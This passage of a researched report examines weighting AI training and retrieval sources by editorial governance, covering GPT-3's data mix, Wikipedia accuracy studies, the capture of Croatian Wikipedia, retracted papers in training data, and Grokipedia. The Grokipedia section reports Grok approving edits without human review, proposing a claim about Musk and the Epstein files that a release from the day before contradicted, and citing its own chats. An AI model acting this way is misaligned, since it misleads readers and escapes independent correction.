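# Weighting sources by their editorial governance in AI training and retrieval

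## What would it mean to weight a source by its editorial governance?

A language model gets most of what it can state about the world from the text its developers trained it on, and many systems that use such models also look up documents before they answer. People run the sources of that text in very different ways. Volunteers write Wikipedia and enforce its rules. Academic journals send manuscripts to outside reviewers, newspapers employ editors, many websites have a single owner with no outside oversight, and some broadcasters take orders from a government.

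Editorial governance means the rules and powers that determine what a source publishes, who can correct it and who can overrule whom. Source weighting means giving some sources more influence than others, when a model is trained or when it answers. Developers have weighted sources for years but have seldom given governance as the reason, and whether they should is an open question.

### Where a source gains or loses influence

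Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. Developers collect trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts each token a little better from the tokens before it. Developers also choose a pretraining mixture, which is the share of training samples drawn from each body of text. These shares need not be proportional to the lengths of the texts.

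Accuracy often doesn't decide whether a source gets into the pool at all. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a crawler for academic PDFs that obeys websites' instructions to robots and does not bypass paywalls. A subscription journal may therefore be missing simply because it charges for access. Developers can also pay to include sources. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, describe training their model, Soofi S, partly on a commercially licensed archive of 916 German newspapers and trade titles. For WebText2, one of its early collections, OpenAI in effect let readers choose the sources. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes how it took web pages that Reddit users had linked to, provided the link had at least three points of "karma", Reddit's tally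 of votes.

After including a source in the training data, developers can use it several times, once, or only in part. They also choose when to use it, and many save their preferred text for the end of pretraining. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a second phase that shifts towards high-quality sources and gives Wikipedia as its example. For the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the switch comes after about 15 trillion tokens, three quarters of the way through pretraining.

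A less drastic method, metadata conditioning, labels documents without changing how much text comes from each source. During training, developers put something like the site's domain (its web address, such as en.wikipedia.org) before each document, so that the model can learn how text differs between sites.

Sources can also influence a model's answers after training, through retrieval, which means fetching documents when a question is asked so that the model can answer from them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, compares this "open-book" setting with the "closed-book" one, where the model relies only on what it learned in training. On Natural Questions, a set of fine-grained factual questions, GPT-3 got 29.9% right from memory, while a system that searched 21 million documents got 44.5%. On the trivia set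 TriviaQA, GPT-3 was ahead by 71.2% to 68.0%. Sources can therefore influence answers through either training or retrieval, and a weighting policy that covers only one is incomplete.

In retrieval, the weighting happens when documents are ranked. A search component scores documents against the question and passes the top few to the model, so the rest have no influence. The score is usually based on relevance, but a designer could add a reliability prior, a number representing how far to trust a source before anyone examines its particular claim.

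The last kind of weighting can arise without anyone choosing it. When the documents given to a model disagree, its answer has to follow some over others, and the model may have a source preference, which is a tendency to believe or choose a text because of whom it is attributed to. This preference comes from training, whether or not the developers wanted it. The mixture of training data can also weight sources unintentionally. Sampling every text in proportion to its length gives the most influence to whoever publishes the most words, even though the method looks neutral.

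### Four questions about who runs a source

Governance is easier to compare as four questions: who decides what the source publishes, who can correct it, who can overrule the editors, and who funds it. The answers below describe typical cases, and individual outlets vary a good deal.

| Source | Who decides? | Who can correct it? | Who can overrule the editors? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
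| Volunteer encyclopedia | Any volunteer, if the others let the text stand | Almost any reader, on a public record | Other volunteers and the administrators they choose | Donors |
| Peer-reviewed journal | An editor, on the advice of outside experts | Authors and editors, by formal correction or retraction | The publisher or learned society, mostly by replacing the editor | Libraries, authors' institutions |
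| Newspaper | Its editors | Its editors, often after a complaint | The owner; sometimes a court | Readers, advertisers, the owner |
| Single-owner site | The owner | The owner | Nobody inside it | The owner, advertisers or supporters |
| State broadcaster | Managers who answer to the government | The same managers, within limits the government sets | The government | The public purse |

The last column is probably the least informative on its own, though it is the one people tend to use. An independent public broadcaster may be publicly funded, just as a state broadcaster is. They differ in the column before it. A controlled outlet is a state-linked news outlet whose editorial decisions the state directs, while an independent public broadcaster is funded by the state but the state cannot tell its editors what to run.

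Deciding what counts as one source is also difficult. In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) sorted the citations of two encyclopedias into eight types by the institution behind them, from scholarly work to user-generated posts. Under their rules, an opinion column on nytimes.com counts as opinion, although the domain as a whole is a news site. A newspaper's news and opinion pages may have different editors and standards, and any weight assigned to the whole domain averages over those differences.

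### Governance, reputation, track record and style

Developers tend to use the single word "quality" for several signals that can disagree.

Governance is a source's editorial process. Reputation is what other people say about the source, for instance in a reliability rating, which is a score or label for a whole outlet. Track record is the source's accuracy, measured by checking a sample of its claims and counting the errors. Style is how the text reads, and it is the only one of the four that a program can judge from the page alone. Quality classifiers, the small models that score documents so developers can exclude low scorers from training data, work mainly from the text.

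The encyclopedias that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared show how far style and governance can drift apart. One was Wikipedia, where editors argue their way to a consensus, must cite sources, and leave every change in a public revision history. The other was Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in late 2025 and in which an AI system writes the articles and selects the sources. An earlier comparison by Yasseri, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert cite, found the two closely aligned in meaning and style. Yet in their own 72 matched pairs of articles, Wikipedia gave about 48 citations per thousand words and Grokipedia 22. A classifier that went by prose might well score them alike. (None of this settles which is more accurate, and the 72 topics were among Wikipedia's most heavily revised, so they are not typical articles.)

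Or suppose a newspaper with a good record is sold, and the new owner closes the corrections desk and starts approving the front page. Governance changes that day, but the track record still covers articles from before the sale, raters may take months to notice, and the prose reads the same because the same people write it. Governance looks most useful in cases like this, as an early warning.

It is just as easy to find the opposite case, such as a careful specialist's personal blog that does badly on the table above because it has no reviewer, no outside correction, and nobody who can overrule a mistake. If the blog is right nearly all the time, anyone who has checked it has better evidence of its reliability than its governance provides, and marking it down for having one owner would make the weighting less accurate.

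Governance deserves its own weight only if adding it to a source's reputation, track record and style improves the estimate of how likely the source's claims are to be true. If it hardly ever does, governance is redundant, even if well-governed sources are more accurate on average. Raters may already have considered ownership and corrections policies when they scored a source, in which case weighting governance separately would count it twice.

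Checking a source's track record is slow and expensive, and most websites have never been checked. Governance could still serve as a substitute where no track record is available. That would justify using it for obscure sources and dropping it for well-studied ones, which is close to the opposite of giving famous institutions a bonus.

### Wikipedia's share of GPT-3

GPT-3 remains a good example of source weighting because its developers published the figures. They trained it on 300 billion tokens from five datasets.

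| Body of text | Share of the mixture | Tokens available, in billions | Passes, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 | 3.4 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 19 | 2.9 |
| Books1, a collection of online books | 8% | 12 | 1.9 |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after filtering | 60% | 410 | 0.44 |
| Books2, a second such collection | 8% | 55 | 0.43 |

The number of passes over a source is its share of the mixture times the length of the training run, divided by the size of the source. For Wikipedia that is 3% of 300 billion, or 9 billion tokens, over 3 billion: three passes. The reported 3.4 is within what rounding allows. For the web crawl it is 180 billion over 410 billion, or 0.44, so the run never reached more than half of it. A passage in Wikipedia therefore had roughly seven times the exposure of a passage in the crawl. (The sum gives 3.5 for WebText2 against the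 reported 2.9, a gap that rounding does not explain.)

Sampling by length alone would have given Wikipedia 0.6% of GPT-3's training mixture and the crawl 82%. Wikipedia got five times that share but was still the smallest of the five sources. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert incorrectly call it GPT-3's largest single source.

Brown and colleagues explain the boost by saying that "datasets we view as higher-quality are sampled more frequently", and that they accepted a little overfitting (learning particular texts too closely) in exchange. They were weighting by reputation, in this case their own opinion of each dataset. Governance cannot have been the criterion, because Wikipedia, an encyclopedia with a public correction process, got much the same treatment as WebText2, a collection of pages from any publisher that about three Reddit voters liked.

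A source can also have a larger share of the training mixture than another but be repeated less. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), on DeepMind's model Chinchilla, reports a mixture with 10% news articles and 1% Wikipedia. The news collection was so large that training covered only about a fifth of it, but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. News therefore had ten times Wikipedia's total influence, though each news article had about a sixteenth of the exposure of a Wikipedia article. Anyone proposing to "give journalism more weight" would need to say whether they mean a larger share or more repetition.

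### What developers report now

Calculations like these are getting harder to do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average disclosure score of major AI companies fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque subjects. The index changed its criteria and added companies that year, which may explain some of the fall. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) avoids that problem by applying the same 24 criteria about pretraining to 41 openly released models. Disclosure fell between a release and its predecessor in the same family in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Only three of the 41 models met the criterion for describing what kinds of text the data contained. Meta's first Llama report listed its data sources with their sampling shares, but its later reports have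 no equivalent.

The fullest recent account of source weighting is for Soofi S, whose developers list every source with its planned number of passes, including sources they considered but gave zero. English Wikipedia has five passes in the first phase, where it makes up 0.2% of the mixture, and two more in the second. The first phase stopped before it had used the whole pool, so the actual number for that phase was a little over four. The licensed newspaper archive has two passes in the first phase, where it makes up 1.3% of the mixture, and none in the second. German Wikipedia also has two in the first phase, although volunteers run it in much the same way as the English one. The most repeated German text in that phase, at 8.4 passes, is the top tenth of a web crawl, ranked by a score for educational quality. The governance of the websites played no part in the score. Droste and colleagues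 were building a model that is good at German, and had to repeat a limited supply of good German text.

Olmo 3's developers set each source's share of the training data with as little human judgment as possible. They trained many very small models on different mixtures, fitted equations that predict test scores from the shares, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, under a limit on repetition. The resulting mixture uses a collection of mathematical web pages about 4.5 times and Wikipedia and Wikibooks about 0.7 times, so the latter two make up 0.04% of the total. The search favors whatever raises the chosen test scores, so this small share is not a judgment of Wikipedia's accuracy. *Olmo 3* reports that a different set of tests produces a different mixture. The developers also think that small, valuable sources may help more in a later stage of training.

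Other reports mostly group sources into categories without naming them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* still lists Wikipedia as one of its 19 categories, alongside web crawl text that makes up about 49% of the data in the first phase and 38% in the second. *Motif 3* (2026) names NVIDIA's public training collection as one source and says that its developers gathered most of the rest themselves. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) groups encyclopedias, news and articles in a row labeled "Etc."

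*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that Reflection released in November 2026. Its table divides 23.8 trillion tokens into five rows: English web, multilingual web, code, science and technical text, and other. English web text makes up 35% of the mixture and averages 1.51 passes, with a quality classifier setting how often each document recurs, up to about twice. Reputation affects the selection in one case, when identical code files turn up in several places and the developers prefer the copy from the repository with more stars. The table has no row for any individual newspaper, journal or encyclopedia, so nobody outside Reflection could repeat the GPT-3 calculation for one of them in Beam.

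## How accurate are sources governed by community consensus or peer review?

OpenAI went through Wikipedia about three times while training GPT-3 because its researchers considered it better text than most of the web. Better text is not necessarily more accurate, and researchers have studied Wikipedia's accuracy for about twenty years. Academic journals are the other obvious candidate for extra weight. Wikipedia's editors check most text after it is published, whereas journals review papers before publication and seldom change them afterwards.

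### How Wikipedia settles a disputed claim

Suppose a volunteer adds an unsourced sentence to a Wikipedia article saying that a bridge opened in 1932. The sentence appears at once, and another volunteer who doubts the date can remove it just as quickly, which Wikipedians call reverting. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, note that Wikipedia's editors make and undo changes directly, whereas on Grokipedia a language model decides whether to accept a proposed edit.

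Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires an inline citation for any claim that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, and the cited source must be reliable and directly support the claim. Whoever adds or restores the claim must provide the citation, so an editor who doubts it doesn't have to prove it wrong. Under a stricter rule for living people, editors should immediately remove contentious claims that are unsourced or poorly sourced.

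Say the first volunteer restores the date, citing a newspaper article, and the second, who has a local history that gives 1934, reverts it again. If they keep doing this, they are "edit warring", which the rules forbid. They are supposed to discuss the disagreement on the article's public talk page. According to Wikipedia's dispute resolution page, editors must show that they have tried this before taking almost any later step.

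Wikipedia's guide to dispute resolution requests lists the steps editors can take to settle a disagreement. The informal steps come first. Two editors with a simple disagreement can ask an outsider for a third opinion. Editors can take a more complicated dispute to a noticeboard, or use a "request for comment" to put a short proposal to the wider community. Arbitration is the last step and is for disputes about how editors have behaved.

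Nobody in this process is responsible for finding out when the bridge opened. The date in the article depends on which sources the editors accept, and they keep a public list of sources they have rated. If good sources disagree, the date also depends on what the editors who take part can agree to write.

There are good reasons to expect community editing to catch errors. Any reader who notices a mistake can fix it without permission, and removing a doubtful claim takes less work than defending it. Disagreement may also help, since people who dislike a claim have a motive to check its footnote. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History*, a 2026 overview of research on Wikipedia, describes a study in which articles on contentious topics tended to become better when their editors were more ideologically polarized.

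The weaknesses are also fairly predictable. Editors check whether a source supports a claim, so they will reproduce the source's mistakes. Errors also remain unless someone notices them, so the 1932 date will stay, whatever the policy, if no one who knows about bridges reads the article. The same overview mentions research on "underproduced" topics, where article quality lags behind readers' interest.

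### Counting Wikipedia's errors

The best-known test is still the journal Nature's 2005 comparison of Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica, which Giles reported in *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*. Nature's journalists chose entries on a broad range of scientific subjects from both websites and sent 50 pairs to experts, without telling them which entry came from which encyclopedia. They got 42 usable reviews back. The reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misinterpretations of important concepts. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per Wikipedia entry and three per Britannica entry.

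Nature concluded that Wikipedia comes close to Britannica in accuracy. Britannica pointed out that Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies. It also disputed the whole comparison, partly because reviewers had seen excerpts or compilations of some of its articles, and partly because Nature had not checked the reviewers' complaints. Nature acknowledged the compilations but stood by its conclusions.

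The sample was also small. The study found only four serious errors in each encyclopedia, so one's true rate of serious errors could easily be several times the other's. A single entry, on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, had 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica, which accounts for more than a quarter of the total gap. The study is decent evidence that in 2005 unpaid volunteers, who needed no credentials, were close to professional editors in accuracy on scientific subjects, but it is poor evidence about history or politics, or about Wikipedia today.

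Newer studies are much larger or more systematic, but they measure other things. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) looked for places where the English Wikipedia contradicts itself. They randomly sampled 700 short factual statements from a copy dated November 1, 2024, and used a language model with a search tool to search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting statements. The program flagged 44 statements, and people confirmed 23 of those, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval, 1.6% to 5.0%). This figure is a lower bound because the program may have missed some contradictions.

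One of their examples, from a separate collection of claims, concerns a French nobleman who was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. Wikipedia's table of the dukes dated the creation of the title to 1492, the year of his birth. An editor of either page would have had little reason to look at the other.

Wikipedia's true error rate could be lower or higher than 3.3%. When two statements conflict, the sampled one may be correct, and some conflicts come from differing definitions, with no mistake on either side. The figure also leaves out false statements that no other article contradicts.

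Semnani and colleagues also report rates of 17.7% for history, 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. Even the mathematics rate is well above the overall 3.3%, so these figures were probably calculated on a different basis. There are also only 23 confirmed cases, too few to divide among subjects with much confidence. It is still plausible that history does worse than mathematics. In a larger set of contradictions that the researchers assembled, more than half were about numbers, and 42% of those numbers were off by one, often in a date.

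They then gave the program to eight experienced Wikipedia editors, who found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with search engines and chatbots. The trial was tiny, but the result fits the way Wikipedia works. Its procedures are for settling disputes that someone has already raised, and an editor is unlikely to notice a contradiction between two articles without reading both.

*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci et al., 2025) used a language model to compare roughly 100,000 claims from the main text of 1,485 Wikipedia biographies with the web pages cited for them. The cited pages did not support 26.5% of the claims. The main text also did not support 19.3% of the claims in the articles' introductions, which should summarize it. Birth and death dates were common among these unsupported claims.

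This figure is even further from being an error rate. A sentence may rest on a printed book or a paywalled article that the program could not open, and editors often use one footnote to cover a whole paragraph. The judgments are also rough. When people did the same task, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. A claim can be true without a working footnote, but the verifiability policy is supposed to let any reader check it, and readers with internet access but no library access could not check a good share of these claims.

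All of these figures are for English. Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and in *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*, Cappa, Kong and colleagues (2025) note that volunteers write and update each one independently. They compared tables on the same subject across editions and found factual inconsistencies. A single weight for Wikipedia would apply to several hundred encyclopedias, most of which have no accuracy study comparable to the English ones.

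### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia and used it to promote far-right views. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) gives the example of Jasenovac, one of the largest concentration camps in Europe during the Second World War. It was run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that then ruled Croatia. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a "concentration and extermination camp". Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave historians' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as the far lower figures of known deniers.

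Those lower figures came with sources. Requiring citations is not much protection once the people who decide which sources are reliable have an agenda.

Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions and volunteers who work across Wikipedia, to find out how this had happened. The founders of the Croatian edition became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, one of the new administrators was practically the only active "bureaucrat", a user who can appoint and remove administrators. Another of them set up private channels on Discord and Telegram, where the group agreed on its positions before presenting them in public.

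According to one interviewee, this second man also installed friendly administrators and two "checkusers", who can use technical data about accounts to detect abuse. One checkuser later fabricated such data. The group reverted the changes of editors who objected and blocked their accounts. It did nearly all of this with ordinary administrator powers, and it had removed the people who might have stopped it.

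The Serbian edition had similar problems with nationalism but largely avoided the same outcome. One of its founders described giving administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and bureaucrat rights after two months. This meant that no small group could control the appointments.

The figures for the four editions in closely related languages only partly support the conclusion that small communities are vulnerable and large ones are safe.

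| Edition | Articles | Active editors, monthly average since 2016 | Captured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | No |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | Yes |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | No |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | No |

Kharazian and colleagues suggest that the two smallest communities escaped capture because they were not worth capturing. The Bosnian edition had fewer readers, and the Serbo-Croatian one had no national audience to win over. In their account, the Croatian edition was captured because it was a valuable target, had been slow to let new people into positions of power, and ran on personal relationships more than on formal rules. They offer these explanations as propositions, which seems right given that they rest on 15 interviews about a handful of communities. However, several interviewees said that Wikipedia's protections against disinformation need a lot of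 editors, and one added that even the English Wikipedia may not have enough for its less visible articles.

The Croatian and Serbian editions of Wikipedia show why it is hard to score sources by their governance. Both had the same software and founding principles, and both let almost anyone edit. A developer recording who decides, who corrects and who can overrule whom would have given the same answers for each. They differed in who actually held the powerful positions and how a newcomer could get one. An outsider could perhaps have spotted this from public logs of appointments and blocks, but not from the rules.

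Wikipedia's community eventually corrected the problem. By 2020, many of the administrators had lost their positions, largely through the efforts of volunteers. In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, published an assessment that called the affair "project capture". By then it had lasted about nine years, and anyone who copied the Croatian edition for training data in 2018 got the "labor camp" version.

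### What referees check

Referees, the outside experts who advise a journal's editor, read a manuscript to see whether the methods suit the question, whether the conclusions follow from the reported results, and whether the authors have overlooked earlier work. They seldom repeat an experiment and often do not see the raw data, so they mostly have to assume that the authors did what they describe.

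Peer review sometimes misses serious problems, even in the best journals. Nature published a paper reporting superconductivity at close to room temperature and later retracted it. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026), the paper did not accurately reflect where the materials came from, how the researchers made the measurements, or how they processed the data. A referee with only the manuscript would have had great difficulty noticing any of these problems.

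Replication gives a rough idea of how often published results hold up. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large on average. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from the prestigious journals *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 of them replicated.

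A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was wrong, because the repeat may have differed in some way that mattered. These percentages also can't be assumed to hold in chemistry or mathematics. Neither project had a comparison group of papers that referees had rejected or never seen, so the results can't show how much worse the literature would be without peer review. They do show that a model that treated every peer-reviewed finding in psychology as established fact would often be wrong.

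Referees look for honest mistakes and are much less able to deal with organized fraud. Paper mills are businesses that produce fake or worthless papers and sell authorship of them. Some also supply the referees or have an editor at the journal who helps them. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that 45 editors at the journal PLOS ONE had handled just over 1% of its papers but about 30% of those it later retracted. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025), a defense of the encyclopedia's reliability, cites a July 2025 report that the publisher Frontiers would retract 122 articles and had linked thousands more, at other publishers, to an "unethical" network.

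This looks much like Croatian Wikipedia. A few people gain the positions that control what appears, while reviews and decision letters continue as before. Readers see the same journal name and format whether a paper passed a corrupt review or an honest one.

### When the correction misses the copy

Wikipedia and journals also correct mistakes differently. A Wikipedia editor overwrites the error, so a developer who downloads the encyclopedia the next day gets the corrected version. A journal that retracts a paper publishes a separate notice, while copies of the paper usually remain in circulation. A developer who collected only the paper therefore has the uncorrected error, even if the journal handled the retraction well.

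Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched by title and year for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. About 12,229 of them, or roughly one in three, were in peS2o, a public collection of academic papers for training language models. For health and biology papers, the share was nearly half. In a checked sample of 145 of the papers found, the collection contained no mention of the retraction for 115, or 79% (with a range of 72% to 85%). If the same share holds for the rest, about 9,700 retracted papers would appear as ordinary science in a model's training data.

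Retracted papers make up a very small part of peS2o, which contains tens of millions of papers, and removing them would hardly change its average accuracy. But a retracted trial could still lead to a wrong answer for someone who asks about the treatment it tested. Retraction notices often give several reasons. Among the matches, 27% of the notices mentioned errors or unreliable results, 22% a paper mill or manipulated peer review, and 17% duplicated or manipulated images. Some of the other papers, such as the 10% whose notices mentioned duplicate publication, may well contain true findings.

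There are reasons for caution about the measurement. An AI model did the reading and classification, and the only person to review any of it was a law student who checked a few of the legal examples. The title matching fell short of the standard Gracia had set in advance on its first test, so the total relies on a second check, in which 145 of 150 matches were right. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool. But the study lists its failed checks, and an error of a few hundred papers either way would not matter much here.

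Corrections can also fail to reach copies of texts outside science. When the European Union finds a mistake in the published text of a law, it issues a corrigendum, which gives the correct wording but leaves the original publication unchanged. Gracia looked for 2,082 such mistakes in a dataset of EU law, and 1,989 of them (95.5%) were still there. In a random sample of 100, 46 affected the substance of the law. For instance, the French text of one directive first required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, when the correct period was two. The EU has about as much authority over its own laws as any publisher could have over a text, but most of its corrections still hadn't reached the dataset.

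Wikipedia is also slower to deal with retracted papers than its procedures would allow. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. In 51.5% of cases, an editor had added the citation before the retraction. In another 20.1%, an editor added it afterwards without a warning. These problem citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before an editor removed them or put a visible warning in the text.

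That standard is demanding because warnings that appear only in the list of references don't count. A program called RetractionBot adds such warnings, and the citations it flagged tended to be properly repaired sooner. Repairs took longer for papers with many academic citations, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

Scientists are not much better at avoiding retracted papers. Gracia drew 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an index of academic work. Later papers were still citing 212 of these (53%) a year or more after the retraction. Most had only a few such citations, and a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 citations. Of the 24 citations that Gracia could check, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results, though some authors presumably cite retracted papers to criticize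 them. Errors can thus survive in papers that have not been retracted, and a filter for retracted papers would not find them there.

### Do models know about the corrections?

A model might still learn about a retraction elsewhere, such as from news coverage or a blog. Thelwall tested this with 161 retracted articles that should have been easy to identify. They were chosen from those with the most attention on social media, and all had been withdrawn at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave three open-weight models, without internet access, the title and abstract of each article and asked whether it had been retracted.

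| Model | Said the article was not retracted | Correctly said it was |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 82% | 29 of 161 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 84% | 25 of 161 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 88% | 19 of 161 |

All three models correctly identified the same 14 articles as retracted, where chance would predict fewer than one, so they had some information about retractions. They almost never labeled unretracted articles as retracted, producing only 28 false reports from titles and abstracts in a benchmark of 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals. But their explanations for the retractions they identified were often wrong. For the superconductivity paper, Gemma 3's explanation included data fabrication, which does not appear in the passages Thelwall quotes from the retraction notice.

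The results may understate the models' knowledge because of how the question was worded. It told them to answer "from its title and abstract", and many replied that nothing there indicated a retraction, which was true but didn't answer whether the article had been retracted. The models are also small by the standards of late 2026, and a system with web search could look the article up.

Thelwall also tested whether the same models could identify unsound papers, by asking them whether published articles contained clear errors of method. Depending on the model and the journal, they flagged between 58% and nearly 100% of the articles on which they gave a usable answer. A few of the reported errors were plausible, but the models flagged too many articles for the test to distinguish unsound papers from sound ones.

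Gracia ran a similar test on EU law, with 59 questions whose answers differ between the original and the corrected text. Five models gave neither version in 57% of their answers. Of the answers that gave one version, 45% gave the erroneous one. Gracia could not show that uncorrected training data caused these errors. A model trained on a legal collection that includes the uncorrected dataset showed no stronger preference for the errors than the general model it was built from.

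When shown the two versions side by side without labels, the models chose the corrected one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When each version carried its date and a label identifying it as the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time. This test was easy because the label largely reveals the answer. The label was also in the prompt, and Gracia did not measure its effect in training data.

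Developers can at least identify retracted papers with existing data. OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 papers in Gracia's sample as retracted, and Crossref, which registers academic papers, distributes a list of retractions that anyone can download. A developer could use these records to drop or label retracted papers without first deciding how far to trust peer review. Giving journals more weight without doing this would also give retracted papers more weight.

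## What changes when one owner or one government controls a source?

Volunteers removed the group that had taken over the Croatian Wikipedia, though it took them about nine years. Nobody could do that at many other sources, where one company or government decides what appears and no outsider can overrule it. Grokipedia is a useful example of company control because researchers can compare it with Wikipedia article by article. Government control affects far more text, and researchers have also tested how that text changes a model's answers.

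### Who can change a Grokipedia article?

xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, with 885,279 articles that its language model, Grok, had written or adapted from Wikipedia. Elon Musk considered Wikipedia too liberal. According to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Musk said that programmers had told the model to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

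Readers could not edit Grokipedia's articles at first. A few weeks later, xAI added the system described in *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*. A reader highlights text, clicks a button, and fills in a form with the proposed change and, optionally, sources. Grok reviews the proposal and makes the edit if it approves. The median suggestion used to get a decision in about three minutes, according to a Tow Center for Digital Journalism analysis cited by DiResta and Robertson (2026) in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*.

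Grok soon became the main contributor as well. Columbia Journalism Review reported in early 2026 that the model was making more than three-quarters of the suggestions and approving edits with no human involved. On January 31 it suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, although a batch released the day before had mentioned him several times. Those mentions are not evidence of wrongdoing.

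On Grokipedia, Grok writes the articles and decides on corrections to them, while xAI pays for the site and can overrule Grok by changing the model or its instructions. A reader who disagrees with a decision has nobody else to appeal to. *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* (McGrady, 2025) describes this as a return to an older way of running reference works. That approach could produce good encyclopedias. Britannica also had a single owner when it did slightly better than Wikipedia in Nature's 2005 comparison, but it employed professional editors.

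### The sources Grokipedia cites

Shortly after Grokipedia launched, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 of its articles for *What did Elon change?* and compared them with Wikipedia articles that had exactly the same titles. To see how much of the text was new, they split each article into overlapping 250-token passages, used a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how closely the lists agreed, with 1 as a perfect match.

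Fifty-six percent of the articles carry a notice that they adapt Wikipedia's text under its free license. Their average similarity to Wikipedia is 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the others. Some articles without the notice also copy from Wikipedia. For example, the article on an Indian power station repeats a Wikipedia sentence, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

Triedman and Mantzarlis then looked up the cited websites in the list of rated sources that Wikipedia's editors keep.

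| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to "blacklisted" sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for Grokipedia articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Grokipedia cites a blacklisted source in 5.5% of its articles, nine times Wikipedia's rate. Some of that gap comes from length, because Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources overall, which gives each article more chances to include a blacklisted one. As a share of all citations, blacklisted sources are a little under four times as common in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia.

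The difference is larger where Grok kept less of Wikipedia's text. Among 2,056 articles on topics that Wikipedia's editors classify as controversial, 93% lack the notice and 21.7% cite at least one blacklisted source.

Wikipedia has an advantage in this comparison because its own editors made the list and discourage one another from using its lowest-rated sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with a separate set of scores, which combines several expert ratings of news sites. Higher-scoring sites made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The lowest-scoring sites made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, and Wikipedia cited neither.

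Most citations in both encyclopedias go to websites that neither list rates, so these shares describe a minority of the citations. Not every difference favors Wikipedia, since 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains are academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. Triedman did this study independently, but he works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the organization behind Wikipedia.

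Grokipedia had 1,050 citations to a new kind of source, conversations with Grok that users had shared on X, Musk's social network. One of these conversations supports a sentence in its article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. The user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok's reply ended with a note that some of the dirt was speculative. Because Grok also writes Grokipedia, such citations provide no independent check on the claims they support.

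### From poor sources to false statements

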